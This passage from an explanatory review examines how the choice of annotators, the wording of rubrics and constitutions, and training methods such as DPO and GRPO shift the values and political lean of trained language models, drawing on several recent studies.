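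The researchers divided the training annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth group's choices, repeating this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The second figure is only slightly below the rate at which annotators agree with each other.

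The 2.8-point gap is small, but it is an average over every kind of prompt, so the left-out group could still hold opposite views on a few moral questions. If it disagreed with the others on 5% of comparisons and agreed on the rest, overall accuracy would fall by only about 2.2 points. All five groups had also passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so they probably differed less than two independently recruited pools would.

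### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on the judgments of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each answer was rated for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This gave 27,375 ratings (5,475 for each quality) of 1,761 answers.

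An uncensored model wrote the answers and was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Many answers were offensive, and annotators disagreed on an answer's rating in 85% of cases. Women gave higher toxicity ratings than men. Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black annotators rated them higher on this quality than White annotators did. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

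These differences are smaller than they sound. The researchers write that men rated the answers 18% less toxic, based on an odds ratio of 0.82. With that ratio, if half of women's ratings lay above some point on the scale, about 45% of men's would. People within each group also disagreed a good deal about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44).

For each contrast, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. Pooled over the seven models, training on women's labels produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' labels than with conservatives', meaning about five more answers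 in every hundred showed it, and 0.046 higher with White annotators' labels than with Black annotators'. All three differences were statistically significant, but none extended to the other quality. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings rather than men's did not change emotional awareness.

In all three contrasts, the model trained on ratings from the group that judged the original answers more favorably scored worse. The reason is unclear. DPO uses only which of two answers ranks higher, so adding one point to all of a group's ratings would produce the same training pairs. The more lenient groups may have distinguished less sharply between good and bad answers. GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may also be closer to White liberals' standards, in which case the other models might have scored better with a different judge. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85%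 of the time on 50 answers, but this doesn't show whose standards the scores reflect.

Some of the difference may be unrelated to the groups' views. Only 138 annotators were Black, and each rated five answers, so that comparison can have used at most 690 ratings per group. With about three ratings per answer, only around a third of the answers would have had a rating from a Black annotator, so the two groups' models must have learned partly from different answers. Training models on two random, equally sized samples of annotators would have shown how large a difference this alone produces.

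The researchers don't report repeating runs with different random seeds either, although pooling seven models should partly cancel out chance variation between runs. Individual runs varied on things that annotators' politics shouldn't affect. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.3% after training on liberals' labels and 57.5% after training on conservatives'. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with the conservatives' labels.

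### Combining the same people's ratings differently

Ali and colleagues also kept the whole pool and changed how they turned its toxicity ratings into training data. They again used DPO to train every model in this part of the study. The table shows how much training reduced average toxicity, on the scale from 0 to 1. The label counts for the merged and filtered sets are estimates from the figures above, since the paper doesn't state the size of each training set.

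| Labels used | Approximate number | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| All ratings, merged into three points | 5,475 | −0.225 |
| All ratings, merged into two points, neutral ones dropped | Under 5,475 | −0.198 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
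| Unanimous ratings only | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, which is more than twice the difference between women's and men's labels. The difference between keeping all the ratings and keeping only unanimous ones was 0.203. Changing the scale mattered less. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than a two-point scale, which is about as large as the group effects. However, the researchers created the coarser scales by merging five-point ratings, and annotators might have answered differently if they had been asked a yes/no question.

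The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, which majority voting suppresses. Two rows of the table count against this explanation. Choosing one rating at random preserves the minority's share across many answers, because every rating is equally likely to be chosen, yet this method did slightly worse than majority voting. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves no record of disagreement.

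A simpler explanation is that the methods retain different amounts of information. Random selection discards about two thirds of the ratings. Averaging produces the same number of labels, but each label uses all the ratings for its answer, so individual errors partly cancel out. Majority voting should have a similar advantage, but with about three annotators and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. If an answer receives ratings of 1, 3 and 4, the rule breaks the tie at random, which is the same as choosing one person's rating. That would explain why majority voting and random selection scored almost alike. Requiring unanimity leaves so few labels that a weak result is unsurprising. Training on equal numbers of ratings would help separate the effect of dissent from that of data volume.

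The training method made a larger difference than the choice of rater group. The researchers compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of those answers. When models were trained on the combined toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020.

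Training with DPO on emotional-awareness ratings alone still cut toxicity by about 0.146, compared with 0.243 for toxicity ratings, so even the question annotators answered mattered less than one might expect. Much of the improvement seems to come from a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant answers, which most annotators would recognise whatever their politics. The starting models had little or no safety training, so they had more room for this improvement than a commercial assistant that already avoids abuse would have.

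### Mixing two groups' opinions in known proportions

Hired annotators differ in ways that researchers can't control. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by training on survey answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans (the party experiment described earlier), college graduates with people who have at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. The majority answers of the paired groups differed on 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

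The researchers reworded half of the questions (the "covered" questions) in 25 ways each and trained only on the reworded versions, leaving the other half "uncovered". For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets, in which the first group's answer was the correct or preferred one in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture of the two groups' answers, except when the researchers were studying an existing preference.

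For a share $p$ of examples favouring the first group, let $\mathrm{Agr}(p)$ be the agreement score described earlier, where 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score is how much further the model leans than its data did:

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

After supervised fine-tuning on a 60% Democratic mixture, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, so its amplification score was $0.72-0.60=0.12$. The table averages amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%. The highest possible average is 0.25.

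| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. Part of this amplification arises because the score counts only the model's most probable answer. Each question had 25 reworded versions. If the Democratic answer were assigned to versions at random in a 60% mixture, it would be the majority answer for about 85% of the questions. A model that matched each question's mixture perfectly in its probabilities, but always gave the likelier answer, would then score about 0.85. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities, amplification fell on every path,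 most of all after supervised fine-tuning, but remained positive.

Although the scores for uncovered questions were negative, the models' answers to them still moved towards whichever group had supplied more examples. Most of this shift happened as that group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and then the answers levelled off. The shift was smaller than on covered questions. Averaged over all mixtures and paths, Llama's agreement score on party questions was 0.36 away from an even 0.5 when the questions were covered and 0.19 away when they weren't. On education, the distances were 0.37 and 0.09. How much annotators' opinions affect the models' answers to questions the annotators never saw seems to depend on the topic.

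When the models wrote out reasons before answering, most of the amplification disappeared, and their agreement scores rose almost in step with the mixture. This may be because the written argument commits the model to a side, and the share of arguments for each side follows the share in the training data. However, GPT-5.4 had written the training arguments to support answers chosen in advance. Today's reasoning models mostly learn to reason in other ways, so it is unclear whether they would show the same effect. Models that reasoned first still acquired a preference, and a 90% Democratic mixture still produced a strongly Democratic model.

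The models' answers to these surveys depend heavily on the format. Reversing the options usually reversed the effect, as the first section described. Replacing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with letters reduced the range of agreement scores across mixtures by 0.04 to 0.19 after supervised fine-tuning, and by 0.31 to 0.60 on other training paths. Much of what these models learned from DPO and GRPO was apparently tied to numbered options.

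Another experiment suggests that they learned something more general. The researchers had politically or religiously slanted models answer ordinary questions, such as school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up a little of the slant. On average, the agreement scores of smaller models trained on answers from opposite teachers differed by 0.015 to 0.056 on covered questions, compared with 0.63 for the teachers. The average gap was positive for every task, including the mathematics problems, which had no answer options. Because the gap is about as large as the variation between seeds in the main experiment, where standard deviations ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, the evidence is stronger for its direction than for its size.

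### When a model already has a preference

The models trained on these mixtures started out roughly neutral, whereas a model trained on real preference data usually leans one way already. To study this case, Liu and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to give Llama a range of party preferences, then trained it again on every mixture.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning could undo any starting preference. All eleven starting models needed a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic to split evenly between the parties' answers. DPO was much less effective at this. After Llama was trained only on Republican answers, DPO with 60% Democratic labels left it Republican (an agreement score below 0.4), 70% made it neutral, and 80% made it Democratic. From a neutral start, 60% was enough to raise the score to 0.75. The theory of pooled labels predicts this pattern, because DPO multiplies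 the odds that the model starts with.

GRPO could not change the Republican model's answers at all, even when it rewarded only Democratic ones. GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, so it can reinforce the answer annotators prefer only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If all eight samples give the Republican answer, they all earn a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from them.

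Preferences that DPO reversed were also easier to undo. The researchers cancelled half of the weight changes from the last training stage and counted how many answers reverted to the other party's view. In a model trained first toward Republican views and then toward Democratic ones, 59% of the Democratic answers reverted, compared with 1% in a model trained toward Democratic views in both stages. Two models can therefore give the same survey answers but differ greatly in how easily further training would change those answers.

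### What limits the annotators' influence

Models usually acquire most of their stances before hired annotators get involved. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked when these stances appeared during training. They compared two popular datasets for supervised fine-tuning, WildChat (real conversations with GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (synthetic tasks and answers).

Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of the change happened in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The researchers suggest that WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position. If so, the source of the example answers strongly affected the model's apparent values before any training on comparisons between answers.

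Later preference training on UltraFeedback changed the models' stances less. The researchers called the change "minimal", but that understates it, because every method tested made the models less neutral. On climate change, standard reinforcement learning with a reward model raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20. DPO barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an opposing answer by 0.10. Both methods used the same labels, so the training method caused these differences.

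DPO had much larger effects on survey answers because each survey pair contrasted one group's answer with the other's, whereas the answers in ordinary pairs seldom take different sides. For example, if two answers to a question about immigration are both noncommittal, a progressive and a conservative annotator may well both choose the clearer one.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives evidence that this is a general limitation. It surveyed representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in total, and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. When a model supplies all the candidate answers, annotators with unusual views often can't choose one that reflects those views. Existing ways of collecting preferences therefore failed to capture how people differ, even on two of the most prominent dimensions of global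 values. Prompting the model to produce deliberately contrasting answers greatly improved how well training methods learned those differences. Recruiting a more diverse pool of annotators may change little unless the developer also diversifies the answers.

The reward model also has its own value biases. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined what it keeps from that model. They used ten leading reward models to score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how highly the models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

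Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than models built on Google's Gemma did. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In one case the same developer had used the same preference data for both, and the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

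The same contrast appears in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models assign to these words before any post-training. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models on both families, using identical data and settings for each. They repeated this with different sources and amounts of data and found the difference "surprisingly durable". Preference labels don't directly cover most of these words, so the base model's associations probably determine their scores. Reward models normally score whole answers, where preferences for single words may matter less. But the result shows that two developers could hire the same people, collect the same labels and still train towards somewhat different values.

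### How large the effect of a different pool could be

The experiments found effects of very different sizes. Replacing one real group with another changed average scores by 0.035 to 0.049, while raising the share of Democratic answers from 40% to 60% changed Llama's agreement score by 0.51 after DPO. Most of this gap comes from how sharply the groups differed. In the survey experiment, "Democratic" meant the answer that most Democrats gave, so the training data treated every Democrat as holding the majority's opinion, even though the two parties' actual answers were distributed quite similarly on many questions.

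As a rough example, suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would choose a particular answer. Raising the share of Democrats in the annotator pool from 40% to 60% would raise support for that answer only from 49% to 51%. In the survey experiment, changing the labels by 20 points moved the agreement score by 51 points, or about 2.5 points for each point of change in the labels. At that rate, the new pool would move the score by about 5 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 2.3 points for a single run, so comparing one run from each pool could easily miss the effect.

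Replacing the whole pool with Democrats would raise support from 49% to 55% and, at the same rate, move the model by about 15 points. Groups that disagree more sharply would have larger effects, and highly selective hiring could produce such groups unintentionally. The estimate also assumes that every pair offers a choice between two opinions. Few pairs in ordinary preference data do, so the effect there should be considerably smaller. Consistent with this, Ali and colleagues found modest differences between men's and women's ratings, and between the models trained on them.

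Most changes of annotators would probably shift a model's answers to contested questions by a few percentage points rather than reverse them, and overall quality scores would barely change. Large shifts require labels that were already close to evenly split, answers that take opposite sides and a model without a firm preference. These estimates cover only people who judge answers. InstructGPT's annotators also wrote many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which stances changed fastest in *Value Drifts*. None of these experiments compared examples written by different groups.

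## Experiments that change the instructions, rubric or constitution

Developers can change the written instructions for annotators or LLM judges by rewording them, reweighting the criteria or changing the content. Suppose a rubric for the pet question reads "choose the less harmful answer". Rewording it as "choose the answer that does less harm" keeps the meaning, so the labels and the trained model should stay the same. Giving harmlessness more weight against helpfulness keeps the criteria but should push the model towards refusing. If developers add a rule against describing physical punishment, the model's behaviour should change wherever the rule applies.

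Sensitivity is therefore a fault only when the change is a rewording. After a change in weighting or content, it would be more worrying if the model did not change. Most of the evidence on rewording comes from studies that collected labels or scores but did not train models. The studies that did train models mostly changed the weighting or content.

### Personal judgment or a written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of instructing annotators. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, so the dataset records a range of opinions. Prescriptive instructions give annotators a rule to apply, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive instructions, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive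 ones.

To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives their average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Question | Supporting material | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
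| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The increase came from the detailed guidelines, since changing the question and adding a short definition made almost no difference. Those two groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts their annotators disagreed about, so annotators given only a definition seem to have fallen back on their own views.

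If annotators split by the same ratio on every post, that ratio would be about 85 to 15 for personal judgment and 97 to 3 for detailed guidelines. The kappas imply that the rarer verdict made up about 20% of labels in the first two groups and 17% in the third. If the rarer verdict was the same in all three groups, the guidelines hardly changed how often annotators chose it but increased agreement about which posts should get it.

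According to the theory of pooled labels, detailed guidelines should make a model less sensitive to which annotators are hired, because few items still divide annotators almost evenly. They also make the model more sensitive to who writes the guidelines, since one sentence can determine how the whole pool labels an item. Röttger and colleagues consider it an advantage that outsiders can read and dispute such a rule, but they accept that guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment.

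The experiment produced labels, but nobody trained a model on them. It suggests that preference data is at risk when instructions neither invite personal judgment nor replace it with a rule, because the resulting dataset is then a poor survey of annotators' opinions and a poor application of any rule. Asking annotators for the "better" answer under a brief definition of helpfulness closely resembles the experiment's short-definition condition.

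### Rewording a judge's instructions

Researchers can isolate the effect of rewording with an LLM judge, because the same judge can label the same items twice. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two instructions meant to be equivalent. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both answered yes or no. Judges can give different answers even to an identical prompt, so the researchers also repeated the prompts and counted only the disagreement beyond that baseline.

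| Judgment | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points |

The researchers set two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After accounting for the similarity of models from the same company, they could show that the losses for coherence and correctness exceeded two points, but they could not show this for preference or relevance. Coherence looks worst partly because it is rated on a five-point scale. When the researchers merged its ratings into high and low, its loss fell to 7.4 points.

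Choosing the better response is the task closest to labelling preference pairs. A loss of 4.5 points is small compared with the 20 to 40% of labels that Gao and colleagues say are wrong in real datasets. But the 4.5-point figure probably understates the effect on contested pairs, because the test used only comparisons with a clear human majority, and the human votes were unanimous on about three quarters of them. Losses on this task ranged from zero to 13 points depending on the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite a smaller test by Yagubyan of two judges, in which switching between equivalent templates changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

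It can be hard to tell a rewording from a change of content. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* included an instruction that asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere. A judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. Every judge had nearly the same apparent flip rate, which showed that the test was at fault. The current version has no such reversals, but the researchers have not had anyone independently confirm that its forty pairs of instructions ask for the same judgment.

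*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved the exceptions in a safety policy from the individual clauses to a section at the front, without changing the policy's content. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's usual inconsistency. The results would have been misleading without correcting for that inconsistency, because GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts after each rewrite but also changed 6.8% when nothing was rewritten.

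In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score essays, summaries and short descriptions using each rubric in its original form, in reverse order and in paraphrase. They then measured how well its scores matched human scores. This agreement tended to shift more for methods that used the raw rubric directly than for the researchers' own method, which has a model convert the rubric into a fixed checklist once and reuses that checklist for every text.

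Fixing the checklist makes scoring consistent across texts, but it also fixes one reading of the rubric. In three repeated conversions of the summary rubric, the number of items requiring a sentence-level quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The source rubric supported almost all the criteria in the converted checklists, so these readings may be equally faithful, but a developer who runs the conversion once would see only one of them. Agreement with human scores is also an insensitive measure, because a paraphrase can change many individual scores and leave overall agreement about the same.

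### When a criterion changes and the judge doesn't

Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when the criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions with written scoring criteria, and reversed the criterion for each one while keeping the conversation and answer the same. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict, but the verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers written by a Llama model.

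Presumably the judge's general assessment of each answer overrode the criterion. Reversing a sensible medical standard is an extreme test, and a judge may be less likely to follow that than an ordinary amendment. Still, the result weakens the assumption that changing one principle in a constitution will reverse every label the principle applies to. A developer who edits a principle and sees no change in the model can't tell whether the judge never applied the edit or training failed to pass it on.

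Even a judge or model that tries to follow a document may find no clear answer in it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The researchers gave twelve leading models over 300,000 generated scenarios that forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording and guidance too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones.

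This study did not change a specification or train a model. The twelve models differ in many ways besides their specifications, so their disagreements don't measure the effect of wording, but they do suggest where to look for it. If two principles conflict and the specification doesn't rank them, a small clarification might settle many labels. Rewording a principle that everyone already reads the same way should have little effect.

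### Turning Claude's constitution into adjustable weights

The most thorough retraining experiment changes the weights on a fixed set of criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 convert Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into separate rubric items, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One item measures whether a model wavers when a user offers a clever argument for crossing an absolute limit. Holding firm scores 0, hedging scores 1, and treating the argument as potentially decisive scores 2.

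Over several rounds of trial grading, AI agents then revised items that graders applied inconsistently and split items that combined different behaviours. For example, they split an item on political balance into one for how fully an answer argues the left-leaning case and one for how fully it argues the right-leaning case. The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. Many of these behaviours hardly ever came up in the experiments. The researchers kept 89 items active, the ones whose scores varied enough to distinguish answers and the ones they planned to adjust.

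They then needed a starting weight for each item. They worked with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of candidate answers on the active items. With the full constitution in its prompt, it also ranked the candidates from best to worst. The researchers fitted weights $w_i$ so that the weighted sum of an answer's item scores $g_i$ predicted the rankings:

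$$r_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{89} w_i\, g_i$$

The fit used Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The fitted weights describe how each language model applied the constitution, which may differ from what Anthropic intended.

To change the priorities, the researchers added two adjustable terms:

$$r' = r_0 + \frac{s_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma_{\text{pol}}\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}}) + s_{\text{help}}\,\sigma_{\text{harm}} \sum_{i \in H} g_i$$

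Here $\sigma_{\text{pol}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{harm}}$ are the standard deviations of the original reward across candidate answers to political questions and to harmful requests, respectively. $H$ is a group of four helpfulness items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult. When $s_{\text{lean}}$ is 1, an answer gains one standard deviation of reward over another if it scores one level higher on right-leaning argument and one level lower on left-leaning argument.

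For each of 1,000 political questions and 1,000 harmful requests, the researchers picked the candidate answer with the highest adjusted reward, and they fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. The prompts, candidates and item scores were the same at every setting, so only the choice of training answers changed.

### What reweighting did to the trained models

Raising $s_{\text{lean}}$ moved all three models' answers from liberal towards conservative. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged the answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The shift also appeared on seven groups of issues left out of training, including abortion, guns, climate and religion. Across the settings, the models covered a range of political lean comparable to that of the existing open and commercial models tested, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range.

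In the helpfulness experiment, the researchers used requests where the more helpful of two answers was also the less safe one. Raising $s_{\text{help}}$ made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request left out of training. The researchers had not changed the weight of any harm item, but harm rose because the answers to these requests that scored well on helpfulness tended to be dangerous. A developer who rewrote only the helpfulness part of a rubric could therefore unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

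The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but putting more weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models, especially Gemma, more liberal. Scores on MMLU and an instruction-following test changed little across settings, so these benchmarks would not have revealed the political change.

Gaebler and colleagues trained one model per setting, all with the same seed, so their error bands cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. A consistent trend over several settings in three models is unlikely to be a seed effect, but a small gap between two neighbouring settings could be.

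The experiment is also better evidence that developers can steer a model than that ordinary disagreements about weights would matter. Even the smallest political adjustment, $s_{\text{lean}} = \pm 1$, was large. The researchers had deliberately written candidate answers that argued each side with different strength, so changing the weights could select from a wider range of answers than ordinary preference data would provide. Training used only the top-ranked candidate, so a small change in weights would affect only the prompts where it changed which candidate ranked first.

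### An unintended weight and a biased set of labels

The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the fitted weight on it was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The same document apparently gave the three models different incentives, so the choice of judge is another source of sensitivity. The signs of these weights are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers fitted 89 overlapping items to 800 rankings, and individual weights in such a fit can be unstable.

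Measuring sycophancy requires a comparison, because a model's praise may be deserved. The grader obtained a new answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion and checked whether the model's verdict had changed. The researchers penalised shifts both towards and against the user's wishes, so that the model would not learn to be contrary.

After training the models on poems and mathematical solutions, they compared the ratings out of five that each model gave the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap in all three models, including on written arguments, which were not used in training. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because grading errors sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score.

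The second problem began with the labels. In a job-recommendation task, the model was given a person whose name suggested a gender and chose between an occupation held mostly by women and one held mostly by men. The researchers reversed each preference that went against the stereotype with probability $q$, which they varied from 0 to 1. Since 42 to 48% of the original preferences went against the stereotype, $q = 0.2$ reversed only 8 to 10% of all labels, but every reversal made the label match the stereotype.

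Conventional reward models learned the bias and passed it on to GPT-OSS models trained on their choices. As $q$ rose, these models made more stereotyped job recommendations and recommended films by gender more often, although no film had appeared in training. Models trained with the rubric changed little, and results for Gemma and Qwen were similar. The researchers attribute the small change to the rubric, which records whether a model treats people differently by gender but not which gender benefits. The fit therefore had no direct way to learn a preference for the stereotype.

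The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers fine-tuned the conventional reward models on 400 job pairs, all subject to the bias, but fitted the rubric weights to 200 job pairs and 600 untouched rankings from the other tasks. Dilution of the bias may therefore explain part of the difference. A restricted rubric can also block legitimate preferences as well as prejudices if no item represents them, and it shifts influence from the annotators to whoever chose the items.

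### New criteria for the same pairs

In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the text of a criterion but kept the preference pairs and their labels. During DPO, they put a written rubric in the prompt for some of the pairs, so the model learned to prefer the winning answer when that text was present. They removed the rubric before testing. Because no judge relabelled the pairs, any difference in results between two rubrics must come from how the text affected learning.

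A pilot of 150 training steps compared a criterion about sound reasoning with one of nearly equal length about clarity. Each was shown with a fifth of the pairs. The model then had four attempts at each problem in MuSR, a set of multistep reasoning problems. It solved 70.8% of them after training with the reasoning criterion and 68.6% after training with the clarity criterion. It solved 17 problems only with the reasoning criterion and 6 only with the clarity criterion.

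If the criteria made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. The net difference is 11 problems out of about 500, judging by the percentages. Ordinary DPO with no rubric also scored 70.8%, so the clarity criterion may have lowered the score slightly and the reasoning criterion may have had no effect. The paired count doesn't measure variation between seeds, and a result on puzzles may not apply to a model's values.

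A later experiment comes closer to testing a rewording. The trained Qwen3-4B model reviewed its own failures and proposed a seven-word addition to a 234-token rubric. The original clause prohibited unsupported assertions but was vague about common knowledge, and the new clause required explicit sources for it. Chen and colleagues continued training from the same model with each rubric, using the same pairs and seed.

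| Test | Before | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |

The seven-word edit made almost no difference on BBH and Arena-Hard, where training for longer mattered much more. On MT-Bench, it recovered most of the score lost during further training with the old rubric, but that benchmark is small, and the edit was based on feedback that came partly from questions in the final test.

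### A constitution drafted by the public

Replacing the whole document is a larger change of content. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on principles that members of the public had helped to write. *C3AI* (2025) reports that participants submitted guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them, and that Huang's team used the votes to select guidelines, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles.

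*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public model performed as well as or better than the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. This retraining result suggests that a developer can let outsiders draft the principles without losing quality. However, Liu and colleagues' models showed that similar performance doesn't mean similar values.

The comparison also can't show which change caused any difference. The public document differed in both principles and wording, and the researchers made further choices when grouping and rewriting. Voting also added an aggregation rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that principles favoured by most participants would govern everyone, which raises the same problem as a majority vote on a preference pair.

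How specific the principles are also matters. *C3AI* summarises earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, in which training on a few general principles about the good of humanity made models relatively harmless, but specific principles gave better control over finer details of behaviour. A short, general constitution may therefore be enough to decide obvious cases but leave contested ones to depend on the judge's existing tendencies.

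### From a reworded rubric to a different model

Researchers have very rarely relabelled the same pairs under a paraphrased rubric and retrained a model while keeping everything else the same. The closest case is the seven-word edit in *RubricOpt*, which changed the meaning slightly and kept the original labels. Researchers therefore still estimate the effect of wording on a trained model from scoring studies.

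In *JudgeSense*, a paraphrase changed 4.5% of a judge's preferences on average. If changes of that size favour each side of a contested question about equally, the label shares stay about the same and the model should hardly move. If they all favour one side, its share rises by 4.5 points. At the rate in Liu and colleagues' survey experiment, that would move the model by about 11 points, well beyond seed variation. Agreement rates can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how many verdicts changed but not in which direction.

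In a direct test, a judge could relabel one set of pairs under several paraphrases, and researchers could then train a small model on each resulting set of labels with several seeds. This looks feasible, since Gaebler and colleagues released 445 fine-tuned adapters (small sets of weights added to an existing model) from their experiments, and a similar number of runs would cover twenty paraphrases with more than twenty seeds each.

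## Resampling: would another draw of labels give the same result?

If a developer repeated a labelling project with the same recruiters, instructions and rubric, the labels would still differ. Different people would sign up, and the same people would sometimes answer differently. Repeating a whole project is expensive, so statisticians estimate how much the result would vary by drawing new datasets from the existing one.

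### Drawing labels and drawing people

The usual method is the bootstrap. Suppose 55% of the 10,000 labels in a dataset favour the more cautious of two answers. An analyst draws 10,000 labels from the dataset at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some labels appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst calculates the share again and repeats the whole procedure perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a margin of error, which here is about 1.0 percentage point either way, as in the textbook formula:

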